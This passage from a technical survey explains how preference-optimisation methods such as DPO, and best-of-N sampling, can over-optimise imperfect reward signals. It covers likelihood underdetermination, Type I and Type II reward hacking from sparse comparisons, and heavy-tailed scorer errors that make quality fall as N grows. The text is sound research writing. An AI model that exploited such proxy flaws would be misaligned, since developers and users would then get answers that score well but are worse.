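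SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it never did much better than the starting model. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also used a small $\beta$ of 0.01, which makes large drift easy.

### Why early stopping is difficult

A developer could stop training at the peak if a measurement that takes little compute showed where it was. One candidate is the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often it ranks a labelled pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both, and there was no visible relationship within each model size. The training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

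Barla and colleagues found the same problem with the loss on held-out pairs. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss meant missing the one with the best win rate. Like the previous measure, this loss is calculated on answers from the dataset, while the win rate depends on answers the model writes. A model can rank the dataset's pairs well even if training has shifted its probability to poor answers outside them.

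The implicit reward picks up features other than quality, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to implicit reward against length for the models' own summaries. Length explained more of the variation in reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more in runs with a small KL budget. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is limited. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's training changed the relationship between drift and quality, but quality still fell at high KL, so length was not the only feature being exploited.

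### Different models with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss determines. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives each the same probability. One label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. If $m$ is the margin in favour of $y_1$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest at $m=0$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely. The third answer does not appear in the loss, so the loss is the same at probabilities of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$, and it stays the same as the model approaches $(0, 0, 1)$. A model can therefore fit the labels perfectly while almost always giving the third answer, which nobody looked at.

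Near-ties produce contradictory labels of this kind because raters split almost evenly over them. Most datasets have one label per pair, so in practice the contradictions will mostly be between the labels of similar pairs.

However, even when the labels agree, the loss does not fix the probability of the third answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which any model that assigns probabilities $(\alpha, 0, 1-\alpha)$ to $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ minimises the DPO loss, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A single label preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is enough to produce this result. A model that gives $y_1$ a 1% chance and $y_3$ a 99% chance minimises the loss as well as one that gives $y_1$ 99% and $y_3$ 1%.

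Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training reaches such solutions. They built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and gave a recurrent network one labelled pair of paths through it. After supervised training on the preferred path, they ran DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three lowered the probabilities of the labelled paths and moved a substantial share of the probability to some of the unlabelled ones. This happened without contradictory labels or a large language model. The loss permits this outcome but does not require it, so the result also depends on the course training takes from the reference model.

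More comparisons can remove the ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is unique if every answer has some chance of entering a comparison. In the example, if raters also compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ and split evenly, all three answers must be equally likely. But a language model has far too many possible answers for any dataset to include them all.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model handles unlabelled answers differently because its KL penalty applies to everything the model might write. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that DPO drops a constraint in its derivation, so DPO's solutions include those of RLHF and others.

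*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows that the DPO loss also follows from an altered objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, the best model for the altered objective gives each labelled answer at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is then part of the correct solution to a problem that has the same loss as the intended one, and not just an accident of gradient descent.

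### Restoring the full penalty

Once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses is wide, nothing in the DPO loss pushes their probabilities back up if both have fallen. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem *likelihood underdetermination*.

To find the cause, they split the DPO loss into two parts. Averaged over all pairs of answers that raters might compare, it has the same gradient as

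$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big)\Big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats another answer, minus one half, and $r$ is the implicit reward. The first part makes answers that usually win more probable and answers that usually lose less probable. The second part measures how far the model's predicted preference for each pair is from 50%. It is zero when all implicit rewards are equal, so it keeps the model close to the reference.

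The second part contains no labels, so developers could compute it for any answers. DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so in the three-answer example it compares $y_1$ with $y_2$ and ignores $y_3$. If this penalty covered all the pairs, it would pull all three implicit rewards towards the same value. Since $y_1$ and $y_2$ each win half the time, the first part is zero, and the best model would be the reference model.

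Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled answers as one combined answer, because summing over every possible answer is infeasible. The combined answer's probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so calculating it takes almost no extra computation. At the optimum, a preferred answer must gain probability relative to the combined answer, and a dispreferred answer must lose probability relative to it. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performs as well as DPO or better.

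The combined answer is also a weakness of the method, because PRO does not control how probability moves among the unlabelled answers within it. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so nearly everything the model might say falls into the combined answer. PRO can still stop the preferred answers from becoming much less likely. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, the combined answer would have included both the other refusals and the compliant answers. Guo and colleagues accept that PRO does not distinguish between the unlabelled answers, but argue that this matters less because the vast majority start out extremely unlikely and their total probability is fixed.

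### Chance errors in rare comparisons

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a different weakness of sparse data. Their concern is with answers that do appear in comparisons, but too rarely for the labels to be reliable. They describe two kinds of reward hacking that result:

- In Type I, a poor answer wins by chance, and training makes it too likely.
- In Type II, a good answer loses by chance, and training makes a good model worse.

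If answer A has a reward of 1 and answer C has a reward of 0, C will still win 27% of comparisons between them. If raters often compare A with other answers but compare it with C only once, and C happens to win, DPO widens the margin in favour of C, and its loss doesn't account for how little evidence there is.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can do serious damage even when the best answer is well covered. They construct problems with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least about 10%, DPO, IPO and SimPO end up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, as does χPO when $\beta$ is at most 1/3. For Type II, they start from the best available model. With the same probability, these four methods and DPO with a supervised term lose more than 0.1, though for χPO and IPO this holds only when the penalty setting is small enough.

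A KL penalty does not solve either problem. It measures distance from the reference model, which is not necessarily related to how often raters compared an answer. Both kinds of reward hacking can therefore occur at low KL divergence, and a plot of quality against KL divergence may not show them.

The proposed remedy, POWER-DL, combines two techniques. The first, POWER, averages log-probabilities over length as SimPO does, but its offset depends on the lengths of the two answers, and it adds a supervised term. That term helps against Type I because a well-covered good answer appears as the winner many times, while the lucky poor answer appears only once. POWER alone still fails on the Type II example.

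The second technique changes the labels during training. At each step, it calculates the label that would stop a pair of answers from changing the model, and moves the current label part of the way there. If raters have rarely compared the two answers, the model learns slowly from them, so the label catches up before the model has changed much and the pair stops affecting it. If raters have compared them many times, the model learns the preference before the label catches up.

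The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. The "base" models were trained on existing preference datasets, and the "instruct" models were trained on pairs of their own answers.

| Model and source of prompts | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Base, UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
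| Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER's largest gain over DPO, 13 points, came from the base model on HelpSteer2, which had about 7,000 pairs, compared with 61,000 in UltraFeedback. We would expect this if chance errors matter most when data are scarce, although the datasets differ in other ways. SimPO is the closer comparison because it shares POWER's length averaging, and POWER gains between 2.6 and 6.2 points over it.

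These scores don't measure either type of reward hacking directly. The theorem about changing labels also depends on how often raters compare the same two answers. In a real dataset, nearly every pair occurs once, so it is unclear which pairs the method protects.

Barla and colleagues address the same uncertainty without counting comparisons. Their method, PEPO, splits the data into parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. It then generates answers roughly in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives them. An answer that has a high probability under one model because of a chance label therefore gets little weight if the other models give it a low probability.

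With two or three models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. At their best checkpoints on Llama, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, χPO 70.7% and DPO with a supervised term 69.7%. PEPO also improved on DPO for Yi-34B. But PEPO takes more computation than DPO to generate each answer, and splitting the data into too many parts lowered its win rate for Zephyr and Mistral.

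### When the model cannot represent the true reward

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, argue that DPO can fail even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. DPO's derivation assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it may be unable to produce an implicit reward that matches the true one. In that case, DPO finds the closest match it can, and which match is closest depends on how often raters compared each pair.

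Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$ all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Increasing $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second, the best one, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO fits that preference by increasing $\theta$. With $\beta=10$, $\theta$ reaches about 0.1. The best answer's probability falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, the first answer's rises to 36.7%, and the average reward drops to 1.97.

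RLHF with an accurate reward model would take all three rewards into account and lower $\theta$ to about $-0.05$, for an average reward of 2.02. DPO would find the same value if nearly all the comparisons were between the first and second answers. More data in the original proportions would not help, because the labels were already correct. Unlike in the under-determined example, the DPO loss here has a single best solution, and that solution makes the model worse than it was before training.

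The analysis assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the model near its reference, but the worst declines in the experiments came at small $\beta$. Misspecification is therefore probably a separate failure and not the main explanation for those declines.

To correct this, the paper's method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every labelled answer. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. In the example, an offset could account for the gap between the first and third answers, leaving $\theta$ free to fit the gap between the first and second.

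Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO raised average accuracy but lowered it in several subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO's large gain may not come entirely from correcting misspecification, because the offsets could also absorb noisy labels that would otherwise have changed the model.

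### Does a falling likelihood matter?

PRO and SquaredPO both try to limit the fall in the preferred answers' probability. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected and is even necessary for improvement. Developers usually begin with supervised training on the preferred answers, so these answers resemble what the reference model writes. In that case, averaging over the preferred answers gives

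$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero before preference training and negative after any change to the model. Suppose the reference model writes in two styles equally often, and the preferred answers are also split equally between them. If training shifts the model to using one style 90% of the time, the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls by 0.51, even if that style is the better one.

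When they plotted win rates against this quantity, the win rates first rose as the preferred answers became less likely and then fell. The argument therefore supports tolerating only a moderate fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. It also assumes that these answers are typical of the reference model, which is less plausible when other models wrote them, as in UltraFeedback. Because the argument concerns an average, it cannot be used to distinguish a harmless change of style from the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues observed.

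Experiments by Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. The best win rates often came from models whose likelihoods for preferred and dispreferred answers were both in the middle of the range. If the margin were a good guide to quality, the best models would have had a high likelihood for preferred answers and a low one for dispreferred answers. With DPO and IPO, very wide margins were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback. Longer answers are not an obvious explanation, because the average length of the models' answers had no significant correlation with the likelihood of the preferred ones.

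Keeping the likelihood high did not reliably prevent the decline. Shi and colleagues added a supervised term to DPO, which made little difference in runs where it barely changed the likelihood. When the term did raise the likelihood, the result could be worse than with a smaller term. They also found a trade-off between factual recall and variety, so the best likelihood level probably depends on the task.

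*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised form of DPO with a supervised term that largely prevents the preferred answers from losing probability. Performance on tasks outside the training target still fell. This loss of probability therefore cannot explain all the harm from preference training, and a developer who prevents it still has to test the model on other tasks.

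## How strongly best-of-N selects, and what the selection gains

We can calculate, without an experiment, how far best-of-N sampling shifts a model's output, because the shift depends only on N and on how the scorer ranks the answers. To find out whether the answers improve, we have to measure their true reward.

### Where the winner ranks

Give each answer a quantile $u$, the probability that a fresh answer from the model to the same prompt would score lower. An answer at $u=0.9$ outscores 90% of what the model would write. If ties are negligible, a single answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N lands below $u$ only if all N answers do, which has probability $u^N$, so the winner's quantile has the density

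$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}.$$

The chance that the winner lies in the top 1% is $1-0.99^N$, or 47% at N = 64.

| N | Winner's average quantile | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 3.9% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 14.9% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 47.4% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.55 |

The average quantile, $N/(N+1)$, is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this win rate can never be higher than $N/(N+1)$ and is lower if ties are common. The win rate is based on the scorer's own ranking, so the 98.5% at N = 64 does not measure true quality.

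To bring quality in, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, define $Q(u)$ as the average true reward of answers at quantile $u$. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As N grows, this average gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The winner comes from the top 0.1% of scores 1.6% of the time at N = 16, but 63% of the time at N = 1,000. A scoring fault confined to that region would hardly show up in a test at small N, but could decide most results at large N.

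After $N$ samples, one more changes the result only if it beats the current best, which happens with probability $1/(N+1)$. If the scorer is perfect and we measure quality by quantile, so that $Q(u)=u$, the fifth sample raises the average quantile by 3.3 percentage points and the 65th raises it by 0.02. For any other scorer, Gui and colleagues show that the value of the next sample depends mainly on how $Q$ changes near the quantile $1-1/N$.

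### How far the output distribution moves

The KL divergence follows from the same density. A winner at quantile $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as it would be from a single sample. Taking the log and averaging over winners gives $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Doubling N adds less than 0.7 to the KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) points out that reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per question. In settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about that divergence before the true objective started to fall.

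The ratio $Nu^{N-1}$ is at most N, so best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely. An answer that the model gives once in a million tries will appear at most 64 times in a million.

The formula is exact when no single answer has a noticeable probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound, although researchers had often treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-N can raise the better answer's probability from 1/2 to at most 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and keeps growing as N increases.

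If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. At $N = 64$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is a negligible 0.008. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence considerably at $N \approx 20$. Studies that plot reward against the formula's value therefore make best-of-N look slightly less efficient than it is.

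### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure how true reward changes along this scale. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with reinforcement learning.

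In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counts against it. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 samples. It returns to the starting score at $d=4$, which would take about 24 million samples. In general, the best-of-N curve returns to its starting score at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times.

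Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it can't be right near there, but it also fits the curves that Rafailov and colleagues reported for DPO-type methods.

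Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as they grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to the proxy's unreliable scores on answers unlike those it was trained on. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter model started from better answers and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

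Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same gain or the same decline. Best-of-N only reweights answers near the original distribution, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from an already changed model. Some of the drift in reinforcement learning may also have nothing to do with reward. A KL divergence of 4 therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

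In the small examples that Beirami and colleagues worked out, best-of-N's win rate was close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size like the one they had for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially.

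### How much the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied such a formula in September 2026. Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The average gain in true reward over the original model is then at most

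$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the budget and once by the data. For the budget, it starts from a model that chooses answers without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far the average can rise when the distribution of choices moves by $K$. For every positive number $t$,

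$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold score rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The second bound comes from the limited data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to the prompt. Choosing any other answer gains nothing on average, because the comparisons carry no information about it. Even with an unlimited KL budget, the developer can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ answers. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which gives the bound.

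Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. With $M$ comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and so learn their full ranking. The developer then picks the best of about $e^K$ of these answers, drawn at random, which stays within the KL budget. Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound when the budget and the data are large. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law, but it may hold only with more data.

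Suppose the comparisons cover about 1,000 answers relevant to a typical prompt. The data cap the gain at $3.7\sigma$, and a KL budget above 6.9 cannot raise that cap. Best-of-64 uses a KL budget of 3.17, so it can gain at most $2.5\sigma$, and a perfect scorer would gain about $2.3\sigma$. N, rather than the data, limits its gain. Ten times as much data would raise the cap only to $4.3\sigma$ and the largest useful KL budget to 9.2.

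In practice, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can justify at most 0.7 more KL divergence. In best-of-N, KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of N, so under the upper bound, ten times as many comparisons could justify ten times as many samples. In the construction that compares every pair, the useful N grows only with the square root of the data.

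A developer can't use the rule to calculate N, because $p$ measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and a dataset doesn't directly provide that value. The theorem also bounds true reward from above but doesn't show that it must fall once the budget is too large.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The answers to each prompt formed 300 pairs, so the largest training set had 300,000 comparisons. The smallest had 600.

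They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each training set size, they recorded the highest average gold score across values of N up to 8,192. They fitted a straight line to these peaks against $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

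The test clearly rules out faster growth. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, because $\log M$ explained 99.0% and the two follow nearly the same line between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better by a small but statistically significant margin when the labels were noiseless.

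Two features of the study's design limit its use to developers. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, and always used 300 pairs per prompt, so the gain may come from a wider range of prompts as much as from more comparisons. They also chose the best N by looking at the gold score, which a developer usually can't do, so the fitted curve shows what the data could support if N were chosen ideally. The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less of a problem, because the law still fitted even though gold scores within single prompts were visibly skewed towards low values.

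### Prompts and tasks behind the averages

Results on single prompts can be erratic even when the average curves are smooth. Gao and colleagues show what best-of-N sampling selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
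| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score rises, drops and rises again. The gold model also makes errors. For example, it scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The curves don't show any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

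Whether selecting high-scoring answers helps also depends on the task. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. Averaging over the five tasks would have made a severe problem in code generation look like a mild problem across all tasks.

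On checkable tasks, generating a correct answer also becomes much easier than selecting one as N grows. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes between the two. If a model is right 10% of the time, 64 samples include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. With a perfect selector, doubling N squares the failure rate, for example from 1% to 0.01%. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that with an imperfect scorer, the failure rate can fall much more slowly, only as a power of N, even when it approaches zero as N grows. If it falls as $1/N$, doubling N takes it from 1% to 0.5%.

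### Repeated answers and the cost of more samples

Best-of-N necessarily narrows the range of answers to a single prompt, but it need not make a model's output as a whole more uniform. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) compared the variety of words across all of a Llama model's answers with and without best-of-2. With best-of-2, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 under one watermarking scheme and from 0.103 to 0.106 under another. Best-of-2 is very weak selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19, so this result is little evidence that variety would hold up at N = 64.

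Best-of-N is also more efficient when the candidates vary, because a second copy of the same solution can't improve the result. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies repeated solutions as a major cause of wasted samples. With larger sampling budgets, its method for training models to give more varied answers matched DPO's best-of-N accuracy with 25% to 35% less computation. On difficult problems, some models sampled with more randomness were less accurate than DPO on a single try but more accurate at large N. The model with the best single-answer accuracy may therefore not be the best one for best-of-N.

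Even with varied samples, each further gain takes more tokens. *StarOR* (2026) measured this on OptMATH, where a model turns word problems into optimisation programs. It selected answers by agreement among the programs' results, not with a reward model. Going from 2 to 8 samples raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.3% and added about 27,000 tokens per problem. Going from 8 to 32 raised it to 24.9% and added about 106,000. Because the samples ran in parallel, waiting time grew more slowly, from 37 seconds at N = 2 to 104 seconds at N = 32.

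Best-of-N with a fixed N generates the same number of answers for every prompt, even when an early answer is already good. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) instead proposes stopping when the expected improvement from another answer no longer justifies the compute needed to generate it. Measured in quantiles, the expected improvement is $(1-u)^2/2$ when the best answer so far is at quantile $u$, which gives 0.125 at the median and 0.005 at the 90th percentile. Raw scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, so the method first puts them on a common scale. The method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers on average.

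Generating answers one at a time saves computation but makes users wait. To balance the two, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use at most two batches. Their rule generates a second batch only if the best score in the first is low enough, and the score must be lower still if the first batch was slow. In simulations, the rule matched the reward of best-of-N with a lower combined total of answers generated and waiting time. Both groups measure quality by the reward model's score, so these savings hold at equal proxy reward but not necessarily at equal true reward.

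## When more samples make the selected answer worse

As N grows, the true quality of the selected answer can fall even though its proxy score cannot, since a new candidate replaces the current best only if it has a higher proxy score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experiment used three language models and 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems, scored by an open reward model called OASST-RM-2.1. The proxy score kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

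### True quality at each score rank

The scorer affects best-of-N's results only through the curve $Q(u)$, the average true reward of answers at score quantile $u$. Suppose 40% of answers in the bottom 90% of scores are correct, 80% in the next 9% are correct, and none in the top 1% are correct. The table compares this scorer with one whose all-wrong region covers only the top 0.1%.

| Answers that are always wrong | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
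|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 43% | 51% | 61% | 42% | 6% |
| Top 0.1% of scores | 44% | 53% | 71% | 75% | 62% |

The two scorers look almost the same on single answers. For the scorer with the larger bad region, accuracy peaks at about 17 samples and drops below single-answer accuracy after about 60. For the scorer with the smaller bad region, it peaks at about 38 samples and stays above single-answer accuracy until about 600.

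Gui and colleagues derive the general rule from the value of one more sample:

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

An extra sample moves the winner from below quantile $u$ to above it if the first $N$ answers all fall below $u$ and the new one lands above it. This has probability $u^N(1-u)$, which is the weight on the change in quality $Q$ at $u$. The weight is always positive, so if $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, adding samples never lowers the expected quality of the selected answer.

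If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V(N)$ does the same. A developer who knows $V(N)$ can then stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help, because no larger N will do better. More generally, $V(N)$ can have fewer turns than $Q$ but not more. The proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have.

The N at which the decline begins depends on where the bend is. A change at quantile $u$ has the most weight when N is about $u/(1-u)$, which is 9 for the 90th percentile and 99 for the 99th. In the example, the decline starts at a smaller N than you would expect from the position of the bad region alone, because the fall from 80% to zero is steep.

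For the same reason, accuracy that rises up to the largest N tested can still fall at larger N. If two scorers differ only in the top 0.1% of scores, their accuracy can differ by at most 3.2 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000.

### Which scoring errors bend the curve

Suppose the score is the true reward plus an error that is independent of it, and a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of 0. An answer that scores $s$ is either correct with an error of $s-1$ or wrong with an error of $s$. If $p$ is the density of the error and $\mu$ is the share of all answers that are correct, the odds that this answer is correct are

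$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}.$$

Whether high scores are informative depends on how much rarer an error of $s$ is than an error of $s-1$. The table gives the chance that an answer is correct given its score, if 30% of all answers are correct. The Gaussian error has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace error has a scale of 1, and its density falls by the same factor for each extra unit of error. The third error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails.

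| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 66% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Student's t | 57% | 52% | 39% | 31% |

With Gaussian error, an error of $s$ becomes rarer relative to one of $s-1$ as $s$ grows, so a higher score is always better evidence of a correct answer. Best-of-N therefore never gets worse as N grows, although its error rate falls more slowly than any power of N. With Laplace error, the ratio of these two likelihoods is constant at high scores, and quality levels off. With heavy-tailed error, the two likelihoods are almost equal at extreme scores, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the answer is correct, and average quality returns to that of a random answer.

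Gui and colleagues prove these results for any bounded true reward, not only for right and wrong answers. They also find that the decline starts at a smaller N when the error has heavier tails. When half the answers are correct, the best N is 5 for Student's t error with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the error barely changes the best N, but it reduces the gain from selection.

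A scorer whose errors are mostly Gaussian is still unsafe if it occasionally makes heavy-tailed errors. However rare these errors are, they account for nearly all the extreme scores once N is large enough. If they affect one answer in 100,000, they can change accuracy at N = 100 by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a developer testing at that N would not notice them.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, a more accurate scorer delayed and reduced the decline in quality but didn't remove it. When the scoring error followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

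### Heavy tails and KL penalties

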